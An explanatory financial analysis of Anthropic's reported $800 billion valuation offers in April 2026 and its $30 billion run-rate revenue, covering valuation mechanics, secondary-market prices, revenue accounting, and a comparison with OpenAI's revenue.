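# Anthropic's April 2026 valuation offers, measured against its revenue and against OpenAI

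## The April 2026 offers and what a private company's valuation means

Anthropic and OpenAI are artificial intelligence companies in San Francisco that train and sell access to large language models, which write text and computer code on request. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and named its models Claude. In April 2026 Anthropic was still a private company, so its shares were not listed on a stock exchange. That month news organizations reported that investors had offered to invest in it at a valuation of about $800 billion. Anthropic had just announced annualized revenue of $30 billion. OpenAI, which investors had just valued at $852 billion, had annualized revenue of about $25 billion.

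The company with more revenue had the lower valuation, but neither the two valuations nor the two revenue figures are directly comparable. The $800 billion is the least certain of the four figures because Anthropic's potential investors had only made proposals, while OpenAI's investors had closed their deal.

The two companies also earn their money in somewhat different ways. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Some connect their own software to Claude through an API, which lets one program call another. Others pay for Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, or for Claude for Work, a version for offices. In February, Anthropic (2026) put its revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion, including more than $2.5 billion from Claude Code. Customers can also use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI is best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released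 in late 2022. *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX* (O'Brien, 2026) described OpenAI as having tried several revenue models, including digital advertising, while Anthropic tailored Claude to be a workplace assistant. Both companies were losing money at the time.

### Two reports and their gaps

Bergman broke the story for Business Insider on April 14 in *Anthropic has fielded multiple offers from VCs*, reporting that venture capital firms had recently made several offers to invest at valuations "as high as $800 billion". Shah (2026) relayed the story for Reuters that evening in *Anthropic draws VC interest at up to $800 billion valuation*. Bloomberg published its own account within hours. In *Anthropic attracts investor offers at US$800 bil valuation*, Mascarenhas, Torrence and colleagues reported several offers for a new funding round that could value the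 company at "about US$800 billion or higher". Their unnamed sources said the talks were early and that a deal could change or fall through. Anthropic had so far resisted the offers, though one source said it had not ruled out raising money in the coming months. The company declined to comment.

Business Insider described $800 billion as the maximum, while Bloomberg described it as roughly the minimum. Bloomberg Law's headline, *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026), dropped the "about". The figure is therefore best read as the point where two sets of anonymous descriptions overlap, and it may not be any one investor's exact bid.

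These were preemptive offers, in which an investor proposes to fund a company that has not opened a funding round, hoping to secure a stake before rivals can compete for it. The American Bazaar noted in its summary of the Business Insider story that sought-after startups often receive such offers and turn them down. The offers come almost by definition from the keenest investors, and the public doesn't hear from firms that looked at the same company and decided to wait.

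Neither report named an investor, gave the sum any of them proposed to invest, or described the terms, such as what rights the new shares would carry. It is also unclear how firm the offers were. "Offer" can cover anything from a written term sheet, which sets out a price and the main conditions, to an informal remark, and Bloomberg also used the looser word "overtures". An investor can suggest a flattering valuation in conversation without the risk of having to pay that comes with signing a term sheet for several billion dollars.

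The two original reports of the offers came from Business Insider and Bloomberg, and readers can't tell whether the two newsrooms spoke to the same people. Most of the many articles that followed repeated one of these reports, so they are not further evidence. Still, the offers were very probably real. Two weeks later, the company had begun to consider bids above $900 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026), and on May 28 Anthropic (2026) announced a completed round at $965 billion.

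Mascarenhas and colleagues attributed the bidders' interest to revenue growth, especially among large business customers. Some of the excitement also concerned Mythos, a new model that Anthropic had declined to release widely because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The $30 billion in the coverage was run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. Investors often compare companies' prices using a revenue multiple, which is a company's valuation divided by a stated measure of its revenue. At $800 billion, Anthropic's multiple on that run rate would have been about 27.

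### More than double, but double what?

Anthropic had raised money three times in the previous fourteen months or so, each time at a much higher valuation. Every funding round has two valuations. The pre-money valuation is the value the parties put on the company before the new investment, and the post-money valuation adds the new cash. Companies tend to announce the larger, post-money figure.

| Round | New money | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation |
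|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $58 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $170 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $350 billion | $380 billion |

Anthropic announced the amounts raised and the post-money figures in March 2025, September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and February 2026. The other figures are calculated from these by subtraction.

Journalists compared the April offers with both February figures. Bloomberg used the pre-money valuation of $350 billion, which makes the $800 billion offers 2.3 times as high. The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers* (2026) used the post-money valuation of $380 billion, which gives a ratio of 2.1. The American Bazaar wrote that the offers would "nearly double" the valuation, but $800 billion is more than double either figure. The fair comparison depends on whether the $800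 billion was a pre-money or post-money figure, which neither Business Insider nor Bloomberg specified. Bloomberg's use of the pre-money figure hints that its reporters understood the offers as pre-money too, but this is weak evidence.

If Anthropic had raised $30 billion, as it did in February, an $800 billion pre-money offer would have made the company worth $830 billion on paper. An $800 billion post-money offer would have valued the existing business at $770 billion. The difference between the two offers is $30 billion, about half of Anthropic's valuation in March 2025.

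### From a share price to a company's value

In a funding round at an $800 billion valuation, investors buy only a small stake. The valuation is the price they pay per share multiplied by the fully diluted share count, which is the number of shares that would exist if all options, share awards and convertible securities became stock. Technology companies pay their staff partly in options and awards, so this count can be much higher than the number of shares already issued.

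A hypothetical company has 80 million shares outstanding. Its employees hold options and stock awards for another 15 million, and its lenders hold notes convertible into 5 million more. Its fully diluted share count is therefore 100 million.

1. An investor and the company agree on a price of $10 a share. Ten dollars times 100 million shares is a pre-money valuation of $1 billion.
2. The investor pays in $100 million and receives 10 million new shares.
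3. The count is now 110 million. At $10 each, that makes a post-money valuation of $1.1 billion, and the investor owns 10 shares in every 110, or 9.1% of the company.

In practice the two sides often negotiate the valuation first and then divide by the share count to find the price, which gives the same result. The investor has paid only $100 million, and the other $1 billion comes from applying the investor's price to shares that nobody sold. If the $1 billion had been a post-money figure, the existing company would have been valued at $900 million, the price would have been $9, and the investor's $100 million would have bought 10% instead of 9.1%. The April offers were not labeled pre-money or post-money, and that difference matters to anyone who owned Anthropic shares.

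Anthropic's figures fit the same pattern. *Anthropic stock*, a page by Forge, which runs a marketplace for private shares, lists the price per share in each round: $56.09 in March 2025, $140.97 in September and $259.14 in February 2026. Dividing the $380 billion valuation by $259.14 gives about 1.47 billion shares. Investors bought roughly 113 million of these, about one in thirteen, at the full February price, for about $29 billion. The price they paid also set the value of the remaining shares.

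Some investors in the February round paid less than the main price of $259.14 a share. Forge also lists 13.3 million shares from the round at $20.93 each and 2.1 million at $233.22, a tenth below the main price. The most likely explanation is that these holders were converting older notes or using rights agreed earlier. The $380 billion headline valuation counts their shares at $259.14, like all the others.

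Between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic's valuation grew 6.2 times, but the price of a share, and so the value of an early shareholder's existing shares, grew only 4.6 times. The rest of the increase came from a larger number of shares. These figures imply that the number rose by about a third. Some of the new shares were sold to investors for cash, which added to the company's money in the bank.

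The February post-money valuation of $380 billion covers all the shares that existed once the round had closed. A new pre-money valuation would cover the same shares, plus a few awarded to employees since then. So if the $800 billion was pre-money, a February investor's shares would be worth about $545 each, or 2.1 times what the investor paid. The 2.3 ratio overstates the gain because it leaves out the shares Anthropic sold in February. If the $800 billion was post-money, the gain shrinks with every dollar of new investment. A $40 billion raise would reduce the multiple to exactly 2, and a larger raise would reduce it further.

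### What the whole company would fetch

Multiplying the share price by the number of shares treats every share as equally valuable, but shares in a private company seldom are. Investors in funding rounds usually receive preferred shares, which carry rights that employees' common shares lack. The most relevant is the liquidation preference, a right to be paid first if the company is sold or liquidated. Forge lists Anthropic's preferred shares with a "non-participating" preference of one times the purchase price. In a sale, the holder can either take back the original investment or convert to common stock and share in the proceeds, but not both.

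Suppose a buyer takes over the invented company for $330 million. The investor's 9.1% would bring in $30 million, so the investor uses the preference and takes back the full $100 million. That leaves $230 million for the other 100 million shares, or $2.30 each, instead of the $3 they would have received in an even split. The investor's $10 therefore bought a share plus a form of insurance. Common shares don't have that insurance, so valuing each of them at $10 overstates their worth.

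The effect of liquidation preferences on a valuation depends on the size of the round relative to the company. They can badly distort the valuation of a struggling startup that has raised cash equal to most of its value, but for Anthropic the effect looks small. Suppose investors had put in $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $800 billion, and a buyer had later acquired the company for $500 billion. The new investors' 3.75% stake would be worth $18.75 billion, so they would take their $30 billion back instead. The other shareholders would lose about $11 billion, a little over 2% of what they would otherwise have received. The preferences also tend to lapse when a company goes public, because preferred shares normally convert to common stock at that point, and Bloomberg had already reported that Anthropic was discussing a listing as soon as October.

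The small number of buyers is a more serious problem. If a handful of funds think a company is worth $800 billion and everyone else thinks $400 billion, the handful can fill the round and their price becomes the valuation. On a stock exchange, the doubters could push the price down by selling shares, or by borrowing them to bet on a fall, but in a private company they can only stay away, which doesn't affect the price. To sell all of Anthropic at $800 billion, its owners would have to find buyers for the other nine-tenths or more of the shares, including some who had passed on the round. O'Brien quoted Angelo Bochanis of Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches stock market listings, who expected public markets to bring "a little more scrutiny" and warned that one earnings report could sink a stock.

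A private company's valuation can also understate what buyers would pay. A company chooses its investors, and it may accept a lower price from a patient shareholder instead of selling to the highest bidder. Anthropic turned down higher prices in early April, so its official valuation was below what some investors would pay. An acquirer may also pay more per share to gain control.

Investors, however, can buy little control of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document it filed in October before its listing, describes a special class of stock with no economic rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds this stock and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Some business partners hold shares with almost no votes. An investor who bought every ordinary share would still be unable to appoint most of the directors, so a price for the whole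 company is somewhat hypothetical.

### Other prices for the same shares

Anthropic's shares also had a price on the secondary market that spring. In this market, existing holders of a private company's shares sell them to new buyers, and the company receives no money.

The lowest of these prices was Anthropic's own. In February the company was arranging a tender offer, in which staff may sell some of their shares at a set price. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026), the price reflected a valuation of at least $350 billion before new investment, the same price per share as $380 billion after it. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* (2026) added that outside investors would buy the shares and that current and former employees with at least a year at the company could sell. The tender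 price is evidence of what the company and a few chosen buyers had agreed on in February. Employees who sold at that level received about half, or less, of what the April bidders were prepared to pay.

Caplight, a platform that tracks trading in private shares, valued Anthropic at $688 billion in mid-April, The American Bazaar reported. That was 75% more than three months earlier, which implies about $393 billion in January. Secondary buyers therefore seem to have been paying somewhat more than investors in the February round even before it closed. In April, by contrast, the $800 billion offers were 16% above Caplight's figure.

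Then the secondary price jumped. On April 23 The Next Web's *Anthropic reportedly hits $1 trillion implied valuation on secondary markets* (2026) relayed another Business Insider story, in which Forge's chief executive, Kelly Rodriques, put Anthropic at around $1 trillion. Individual quotes varied a good deal:

- Glen Anderson of the brokerage Rainmaker Securities had just had the chance to buy at a valuation of $960 billion.
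- Jesse Leimgruber, a startup founder who owned Anthropic shares, knew of a growth fund willing to buy at $1.05 trillion.
- Ken Sawyer of the investment firm Saints Capital knew of a shareholder willing to sell at $1.15 trillion.

One would expect to find a seller at $960 billion and a buyer at $1.05 trillion where each deal is a private negotiation and nobody sees all the offers. In an open market, the two should trade at once at a price somewhere in between. Anderson did describe shares disappearing within hours, and the quotes may date from different days. They were also mostly asking prices and expressions of interest, not completed sales, and they came from people who broker such shares, invest in them or own them.

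The volume was also tiny. Garfinkle (2026), in *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*, quoted Caplight's chief executive, Javier Avalos, who had seen about $1.5 billion of interest in Anthropic between the start of April and early September. That is 0.15% of a $1 trillion valuation, and it counts interest rather than trades. A broker told Garfinkle that demand was perhaps three to five times supply. With so few sellers, the price depends on how much the most eager buyers will pay. In April, some buyers were reportedly offering their homes as collateral. Forge cautions that its price "may rely on a very limited number of inputs" and may not be one at which anyone could buy or sell.

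The supply was small partly because Anthropic restricted who could buy its shares. Anthropic says on its website that it does not let special purpose vehicles, shell entities that pool investors' money to buy a stake, acquire its stock, and that a buyer in an unapproved sale would not become a stockholder. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported in May that the company had named eight trading platforms in its warning, including Forge, and concluded that many people may believe they own Anthropic shares when they do not. Forge objected, telling TechCrunch that it never moves private shares without the company's approval (Quartz, 2026). Whoever was right about Forge, some of the April quotes may have been for claims that Anthropic would treat as void. A sensible buyer would pay less for such a claim, while the shortage of approved shares pushed prices up.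 No one can tell from the quotes how far these effects offset each other.

The trillion-dollar price is not independent confirmation of the $800 billion offers. Caplight's figure was $688 billion when news of the offers broke, and nine days later Forge's was about 45% higher. Differences between the platforms may explain part of that gap, but the news probably contributed too, since anyone trading Anthropic shares in the second half of April had read that professional investors were bidding $800 billion and being turned away. The offers, though vague, are better evidence than the trillion-dollar price. They were bids for new shares that Anthropic would issue itself, so there was no doubt about ownership, and they presumably came from investors able to invest billions.

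## How $30 billion of annualized revenue is calculated

The $30 billion figure in the April coverage came from an April 6 post by Anthropic (2026) about buying computing capacity from Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. Anthropic wrote that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million on an annualized basis, twice as many as in February. Its actual revenue for the twelve months to March 2026 was far lower, at about $8.9 billion, according to the prospectus it published six months after the post.

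### Anthropic's formula

In the simplest case, a company that took in $2.5 billion last month multiplies that by 12 to get a run rate of $30 billion. No accounting rule sets the length of the period or which kinds of sales count, so each company decides for itself.

Anthropic's version has two parts because its customers pay in two ways. Businesses that connect to Claude through the API pay for what they use, by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Subscribers pay a fixed fee each month. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, gives the definition from the prospectus:

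Run-rate revenue = (usage fees over the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscription fees × 12)

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost exactly a year. The prospectus measures usage over 28 days rather than a calendar month, evidently because 28 days always include four of each day of the week. Office workers use Claude less at weekends, and a 31-day month would have a higher total than a 28-day one even if daily usage had not changed.

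Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the prospectus, puts usage fees at 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions at 21%. If the mix was the same in March, the $30 billion breaks down roughly like this:

- Usage fees of $1.82 billion in 28 days, times 13, make $23.7 billion.
- Subscription fees of $525 million in a month, times 12, make $6.3 billion.

On those assumptions Anthropic had charged its customers only about $2.3 billion during the window itself. The other $27.7 billion is multiplication.

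The April post did not define annualized revenue. At the end of May, the developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who attributed the same two-part formula to "a person familiar with the matter". The prospectus then confirmed it. Anthropic is unlikely to have used a different method in April, so the formula very probably applies to the $30 billion as well.

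The count of million-dollar customers is presumably annualized the same way, so a customer that pays by usage would need to spend only about $77,000 in 28 days to qualify. Actual spending later caught up with the annualized count. By September 30, more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

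Anthropic warns that the measure relies on internal data that no outside party has verified, and that it is neither a forecast nor a substitute for revenue under US accounting rules. Ehsan adds that it can fluctuate with holidays and can include money from customers Anthropic later finds have broken its usage policies. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its policies or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The same share of $30 billion would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion.

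### The run rate up to April 2026

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* starts its history of the run rate at $87 million, in January 2024. These are the later points that matter for the April offers:

| Date | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion |
| Early March 2026 | $19 billion |
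| Around the end of March 2026 | over $30 billion |

The last two dates are approximate. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* dates the $19 billion figure to early March, while Reuters dated it to the end of February. Anthropic announced the $30 billion figure on April 6 without saying which 28 days it had used.

Over the fifteen months from the end of 2024, the run rate grew by an average of 25% a month, but in the first quarter of 2026 it grew by closer to 50% a month. The last increase, from $19 billion to $30 billion in about five weeks, was larger than Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025.

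### Revenue in the accounts

Recognized revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. Anthropic's grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million a year later and $4.6 billion the year after that, as IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) relays from the prospectus. By quarter it looks like this:

| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Quarter times four |
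|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | $0.197 billion | $0.8 billion |
| January–March 2025 | $0.376 billion | $1.5 billion |
| April–June 2025 | $0.787 billion | $3.1 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $1.382 billion | $5.5 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $2.040 billion | $8.2 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.731 billion | $18.9 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.555 billion | $46.2 billion |
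| July–September 2026 | $16.956 billion | $67.8 billion |

The first of these figures comes from *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The figure for the second quarter of 2025 comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*, the one for the third quarter from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and those for the three quarters of 2026 from Sacra. The other two are calculated by subtraction. Revenue was $4.585 billion for all of 2025 and $2.545 billion for its first nine months, which leaves $2.040 billion for the fourth quarter. Subtracting the second and third quarters from the nine-month figure leaves $0.376 billion for the first. The first two quarters of 2025 then add up to $1.16 billion, which matches the half-year revenue reported in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with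 $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

Revenue for the twelve months to March 2026 was $8.94 billion, the sum of four rows (0.787 + 1.382 + 2.040 + 4.731). The $30 billion run rate was 3.4 times that.

Anthropic's figures for the 2026 quarters are unaudited, as Rijo points out, but they are still much more reliable than a run rate in a blog post. They follow accounting rules, and people who bought a company's shares can sue if it misstates such figures in a prospectus.

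The difference between recognized revenue and run rate had already caused some confusion in March. The forum user latinodev posted a passage from a Reuters article about a court filing in which Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, put revenue at over "$5 billion to date". Reuters thought this was hard to reconcile with run rates of $14 billion and $19 billion. Another user replied with the explanation from the same article, that the $5 billion was recognized revenue from 2023 to the end of 2025. The prospectus supports this, since its three annual figures add up to $5.01 billion. Anthropic's total revenue up to the start of 2026 was therefore about $5 billion, and three months later it was reporting annualized revenue of $30 billion.

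### Why the gap is so wide

Suppose a company sells $1 million of software in January and 25% more in each month that follows. In December it sells $11.6 million, which multiplied by 12 gives a run rate of about $140 million. Its sales for the whole year are $54 million. The run rate is 2.6 times the year's revenue because it is based only on December, while the year's revenue includes the smaller months before it. At a more ordinary growth rate of 2% a month, the run rate would exceed the year's revenue by about 11%.

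Anthropic's growth also averaged 25% a month, but its ratio was 3.4, not 2.6, because a burst of growth in early 2026 raised the run rate immediately but had little time to add to the twelve-month total.

The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) wrote in May that the $30 billion run rate implied $20 billion of revenue over the past year, more than twice the true figure. If the run rate had risen in a straight line from $1 billion to $30 billion over fifteen months, revenue for the last twelve would have been about $18 billion, close to his estimate, but Anthropic's growth was far from linear.

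Comparing a run rate with another company's actual sales can also mislead. Axios wrote that Anthropic had grown nearly four times as much in one quarter as Google did in its best three years, when Google went from about $400 million to $6 billion. But the Google figures are annual revenue, whereas Anthropic's $21 billion gain is in its run rate. Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months rose from $4.6 billion to $8.9 billion in that quarter, a gain of $4.4 billion against Google's $5.6 billion. It is still remarkable that Anthropic gained in three months most of what Google gained in three years.

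### Does $30 billion fit the accounts?

First-quarter revenue times four is $18.9 billion. This is lower than the $30 billion run rate because the quarter's revenue reflects the average pace from January to March, while the run rate reflects only the pace at the end. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the start of the quarter to about $30 billion at the end. The midpoint is $19.5 billion, close to the $18.9 billion calculated from the accounts.

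Splitting the quarter gives a stricter test. If the 28-day window ended on March 31, Anthropic took in about $2.3 billion during it, nearly half of the quarter's $4.73 billion. The other $2.4 billion would have come in over the first 62 days, a pace of about $14 billion a year. That is consistent with the run rates Anthropic announced for those 62 days, which were $9 billion at the start, $14 billion in the middle and $19 billion at the end.

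This test would rule out an invented or wildly inflated figure, but it doesn't prove that the run rate was exactly $30 billion. The dates are known only roughly, so a true run rate of $27 billion would also have passed. At $45 billion, the last four weeks would have brought in about $3.5 billion, leaving only $1.3 billion for January and February together, which is an annual pace below the one Anthropic had already reported for December.

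Anthropic's earlier run rates are also consistent with its quarterly revenue. At the end of 2024 the run rate was $1 billion, and four times that quarter's revenue was $0.8 billion. A year later the figures were $9 billion and $8.2 billion. In both cases the run rate is somewhat higher, as expected for a growing company.

### Objections to the measure

Critics of run rates mostly accept the arithmetic but doubt that the result means much. Martin Peers of The Information complained in April that reporting growth this way was "getting old" and that annualized revenue was not quite what investors needed to know. He wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to go public soon so that they would have to publish proper accounts.

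Ed Zitron, a longtime critic of the AI industry, went much further in October, calling the figures "stupid, made up numbers" of value only to the company and its investors (*Annualized Enron Rate*, 2026). The title refers to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Nothing in Anthropic's filed quarters supports that comparison, but several of Zitron's complaints deserve an answer.

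One objection is that nobody knew what the number meant. Zitron writes that when Anthropic told investors in August that its run rate had reached $65 billion, it did not define the term or name the period. The complaint was fair at the time, because the public had the formula only from anonymous sources until the prospectus appeared two weeks after Zitron's article. The definition can change the figure substantially. OpenAI's reported run rate had just fallen from $70 billion to $50 billion, largely over how to count sales through cloud partners. Zitron also quotes a blog, Irrational Analysis, which alleges that Anthropic's backers had promoted a second July figure, calculated by multiplying a single day's revenue by 365. That would be a very poor way to measure a business, but the blog's author admits to not remembering either number, so the post is weak evidence that anyone used this method.

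Another complaint is that a company can pick its best period. Anthropic does choose when to announce a run rate, and if customers spend an extra $100 million on a one-time project during the four weeks it measures, the run rate rises by $1.3 billion. A reader in April could reasonably have suspected that March was an unusually strong month, especially since the run rate had risen by more than half in five weeks.

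Anthropic's revenue exceeded the $30 billion annualized rate. At that rate, it would have booked $7.5 billion in the second quarter, but it booked $11.6 billion. Lipschultz and Metz (2026) had reported a similar result in Bloomberg in August, based on documents shown to prospective investors. Anthropic recognized $28.5 billion over the second and third quarters together. At the third quarter's average pace, the total since the end of March would have passed $30 billion around October 8, after a little over six months.

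Earlier run rates would also have been far too low as forecasts. Anthropic's run rate was $1 billion at the end of 2024, and its revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion. The run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, and revenue over the next nine months was $33.2 billion.

But all three cases come from one company during an unusual boom, so they can't show that run rates are reliable in general. A run rate understates the coming year's revenue when sales are rising and overstates it when they fall. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth had already slowed by that quarter, and the prospectus warns about revenue, "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

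Zitron's best point is that annualizing makes sense for subscriptions and long contracts, because the customer is likely to pay the same amount again next month, but less sense for usage fees. A business that sends Claude a million documents in March may send none in April without canceling anything. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst named Rolfes made the point more mildly, saying the revenue "looks repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

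The prospectus largely supports them. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had committed by contract to $13.8 billion of future revenue, according to Sacra, which is less than Anthropic had booked in the previous three months. Customers also move quickly from one model to the next. Cape Fear Advisors note that more than four-fifths of third-quarter revenue came from models that Anthropic had released since the start of April. Anthropic has to keep winning the same spending again with new products, and at lower prices. It estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third.

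So far, though, its customers have kept using more. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September. This measure compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, after subtracting the business of those who left. On average, customers who had been paying $1 million in total were paying about $9 million a year later, so the losses from individual customers were small compared with the growth from the rest. But the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and if one of them moved its work to a competitor, the run rate would reflect the whole loss within 28 days.

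## Whether Anthropic's revenue had passed OpenAI's

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI was still well ahead. Sri Muppidi of The Information reported in early March that its annualized revenue had passed $25 billion, up 17% from $21.4 billion at the end of December. Anthropic's had just passed $19 billion. On April 6, Anthropic announced annualized revenue of $30 billion. The April coverage compared that with OpenAI's $25 billion, although the two figures were about a month apart.

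OpenAI's revenue had been growing by about 8% a month since December. At that pace, its annualized revenue would have reached $27 billion by the end of March, cutting Anthropic's lead from $5 billion to $3 billion. But when OpenAI closed its funding round on March 31, it reported revenue of $2 billion a month, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026). That is $24 billion a year, slightly less than in February. Revenue had probably not fallen, since February's $25 billion a year is $2.08 billion a month, which also rounds to $2 billion.

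The two companies may also annualize revenue slightly differently. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026) says OpenAI multiplies its last four weeks of revenue by 12, which covers only 48 weeks. Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13. If that description of OpenAI's method is right, its $25 billion would be $27 billion over 52 weeks.

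The quarterly accounts give a better answer because they don't depend on either formula. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. Multiplied by four, those figures give annual paces of $22.8 billion and $26.8 billion. The end of March falls between the two quarters, so OpenAI's pace then was probably about $25 billion. The same calculation for Anthropic gives $30 billion to $33 billion, depending on whether one assumes steady growth in percent or in dollars. Anthropic therefore led by at least $5 billion at the end of March, if the two companies count the same things as revenue.

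### A $100 sale through a cloud provider

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently when customers use a model through the cloud service of a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft and pay that company for it.

US accounting rules distinguish between a principal and an agent in such a sale. The principal controls the product until the customer receives it and records the full price as revenue, which is called gross reporting. The agent arranges the sale and records only the fee it keeps, which is called net reporting.

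Suppose a business pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon keeps $16. Anthropic considers itself the principal, on the grounds that it sets the price and is responsible for the service. It therefore records the full $100 as revenue and lists Amazon's $16 as a sales and marketing cost. Under net reporting it would record $84 of revenue and no such cost, so its profit would be the same.

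For sales that Microsoft makes through its Azure cloud, OpenAI instead treats Microsoft as the principal and records only its own share, which Futurum Group puts at about 20 cents on the dollar.

| | Customer pays | Partner keeps | Gross revenue | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through Amazon | $100 | $16 | $100 (Anthropic's method) | $84 |
| OpenAI model through Microsoft | $100 | $80 | $100 | $20 (OpenAI's method) |

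When a customer spends $100 through Amazon, Anthropic's revenue rises by $100, while the same spending through Microsoft adds $20 to OpenAI's. Most of that difference comes from the contracts, since Microsoft keeps far more of each sale than Amazon does. Switching Anthropic to net reporting would lower its figure by only $16, to $84. OpenAI's arrangement resembles a license, in which Microsoft sells the models and pays a royalty. If Microsoft also pays for the computers that run the models, OpenAI's $20 is nearly all profit, while Anthropic still has to pay for computing out of its $84.

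Neither company is breaking the rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that "two companies with the same business model" can "come to a different conclusion", depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the regulator (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*).

### OpenAI's $8 billion claim

Within a week of the $30 billion announcement, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in a memo to staff that Anthropic's accounting inflated its run rate by roughly $8 billion. The Verge obtained the memo, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) covered it on April 13, the day before Business Insider first reported the $800 billion offers.

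Dresser objected that Anthropic was "grossing up" its revenue-sharing deals with Amazon and Google. Subtracting the disputed $8 billion leaves $22 billion, and Gizmodo pointed out that this conveniently puts Anthropic behind OpenAI's roughly $24 billion. Dresser ran sales at OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, and wrote the memo to motivate a sales team, so the $8 billion figure needs checking. In the same memo, Dresser called demand through OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon "frankly staggering".

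Subtracting more than $5 billion (16.7%) from Anthropic's $30 billion would put it below OpenAI's if OpenAI's figure is $25 billion. If OpenAI's figure is $24 billion, the subtraction would have to exceed $6 billion (20%). Subtracting Dresser's $8 billion (26.7%) would put Anthropic behind in either case.

Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had repeated the argument to investors. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting standards and reports gross revenue because it is the principal in these sales, according to 龙 (Long Yue) in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In that reply, Anthropic defends its method but doesn't address Dresser's arithmetic. Checking the $8 billion requires knowing how much Anthropic sells through its partners and how much of that they keep.

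### What Amazon and Google kept

Reuters obtained both numbers in September from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. In 2025 Anthropic sold $2.16 billion through Amazon's and Google's clouds, or 47% of its revenue. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for distribution, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales.

The $351 million is only 7.7% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, because Anthropic's direct sales carry no cloud provider's commission. Long's headline puts the 47% and the 16 cents next to each other, so a reader could easily take the 16 cents as a share of all Anthropic's revenue. A deduction that large would be almost exactly enough to erase the April lead.

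If the partners took the same 7.7% of the $30 billion, they received about $2.3 billion a year. Anthropic's net run rate would then have been $27.7 billion, still roughly $3 billion above OpenAI's.

For Dresser's figure to be right, the partners would have had to keep much more. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and 48% of the $30 billion is $14.4 billion. The partners would have had to keep about 56% of that to account for $8 billion, and 35%, more than twice the 2025 rate, to erase even a $5 billion lead. At the 2025 rate, Anthropic would have had about $25.1 billion left even if it had made every sale through a cloud provider.

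These calculations assume that the commission in early 2026 was close to the 2025 average. A source familiar with the company's finances gave Axios a similar estimate, that net reporting would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6–10%, or $1.8 billion to $3 billion of the $30 billion. Writing in The Information in April, without the prospectus, Muppidi also concluded that Anthropic had likely passed OpenAI, even after allowing for some of the accounting differences.

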